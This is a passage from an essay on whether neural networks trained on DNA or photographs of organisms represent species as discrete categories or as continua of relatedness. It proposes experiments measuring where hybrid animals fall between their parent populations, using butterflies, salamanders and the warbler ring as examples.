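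Models of DNA depend less on the names people give to species. In 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI systems, examined Evo 2, a model trained to predict DNA sequences. Goodfire reported that the model's representations of bacterial genomes lie on a curved surface, and that distance along the surface reflects evolutionary distance. Evolutionary distance varies continuously, so this is mainly evidence that the model represents a continuum of relatedness. To find out whether it also represents species as separate groups, researchers would need to compare its representations of many genomes within each species and look for a gap like the one microbiologists find near 95% genome identity.

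BioCLIP 2, a vision model, was trained on about 200 million pictures of organisms labeled with their scientific names. Its developers reported in 2025 that differences within a species, such as those between males and females or young and adults, lie in directions roughly perpendicular to the differences between species. Because the model was trained to match pictures to names, its separation of species is weak evidence that it found natural groups. The arrangement within species is more interesting because scientific names don't indicate an animal's sex or age. It also shows that a network can learn to distinguish categories without discarding the variation within them.

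Hybrids would be a harder test. Entrants in one machine-learning challenge had to identify hybrids between subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies in photographs, including crosses absent from the training images. A system can succeed whether it represents the hybrids as halfway between their parents or somewhere else entirely, as long as it separates them from both. Success therefore shows that the system can recognise hybrids, but not whether it represents ancestry as a category or a quantity.

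### An experiment with hybrids

A more direct experiment would measure where hybrids land in a network's representation. Suppose *a* and *b* are the average representations of pure individuals from two populations, and *h* is the representation of a hybrid. Its position along the line between the parents is

*t* = (*h* − *a*)·(*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²

This is 0 at the average for population A, 1 at the average for population B and 0.5 halfway between them. Researchers would also measure how far the hybrid is from the line.

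| Where first-generation hybrids land | Position *t* | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
| Between the parents | About 0.5 | Similar to pure individuals |
| Inside one parent's group | About 0 or 1 | Similar to pure individuals |
| Apart from both | Any value | Much greater |

If the network placed hybrids apart from both parent populations, it might have a separate concept of a hybrid. If it placed only first-generation hybrids apart, it might be tracking both overall ancestry and the share of markers with one copy from each population.

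Researchers would then plot *t* against each animal's hybrid index, its share of B ancestry. A steady rise in *t* would suggest that the network represents ancestry as a quantity, while a sudden jump would suggest a category with its boundary at the jump.

The way researchers calculate a genome's representation could decide the result in advance. Suppose a DNA model reads a genome in 1,000 separate pieces and researchers average the representations of those pieces. A hybrid with 500 pieces typical of each population would fall about halfway between the parents, whatever the model had learned. To avoid this, researchers would have to use a model that reads markers from across the genome together, or study a later stage at which the model combines the pieces.

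Photographs avoid this problem, but a first-generation hybrid will look like one of its parents if the genes for that parent's wing pattern are dominant. Researchers should therefore compare the network's representation with simple measurements of colour and pattern from the same pictures. If the measurements changed gradually with ancestry but the representation changed abruptly, the network would have added the boundary. Researchers should also include networks that learned without species names, because the names could cause an abrupt change.

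To test whether concepts are separate, researchers would need to train several networks, with different starting points and preferably different designs, and compare their boundaries. Suppose one network put the boundary at 45% B ancestry and another at 55%. In a hybrid swarm where every level of ancestry was equally common, they would classify 10% of the animals differently. On Palomar Mountain, they would differ on at least the 22 probable first-generation hybrids, or 7% of the 335 salamanders. They would probably classify all 59 newly sampled warblers in central Siberia the same way, because the only intermediate bird had about three-quarters eastern ancestry.

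The comparison between isolated populations and a hybrid swarm also predicts that a network trained on genomes from central Siberia will represent the warblers as two separate groups, while one trained on genomes from the western Himalaya will represent them along a curve. If both networks formed two groups, that would suggest that networks sort data into categories even when a quantity would summarize the data better.

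Researchers could test this further by training networks on genomes from the whole warbler ring, without population names, and using each network's representation to divide the birds into two groups. Because the ring is closed, this takes two cuts. One would probably fall in Siberia, where the end forms meet, and the other would have to separate neighbouring populations somewhere along the southern route. If the second cut fell at the same sharp genetic transition in different networks, the networks would share a boundary that people can also find. If the second cuts were scattered along the route, the networks would have near-copies of the concepts "western warbler" and "eastern warbler".
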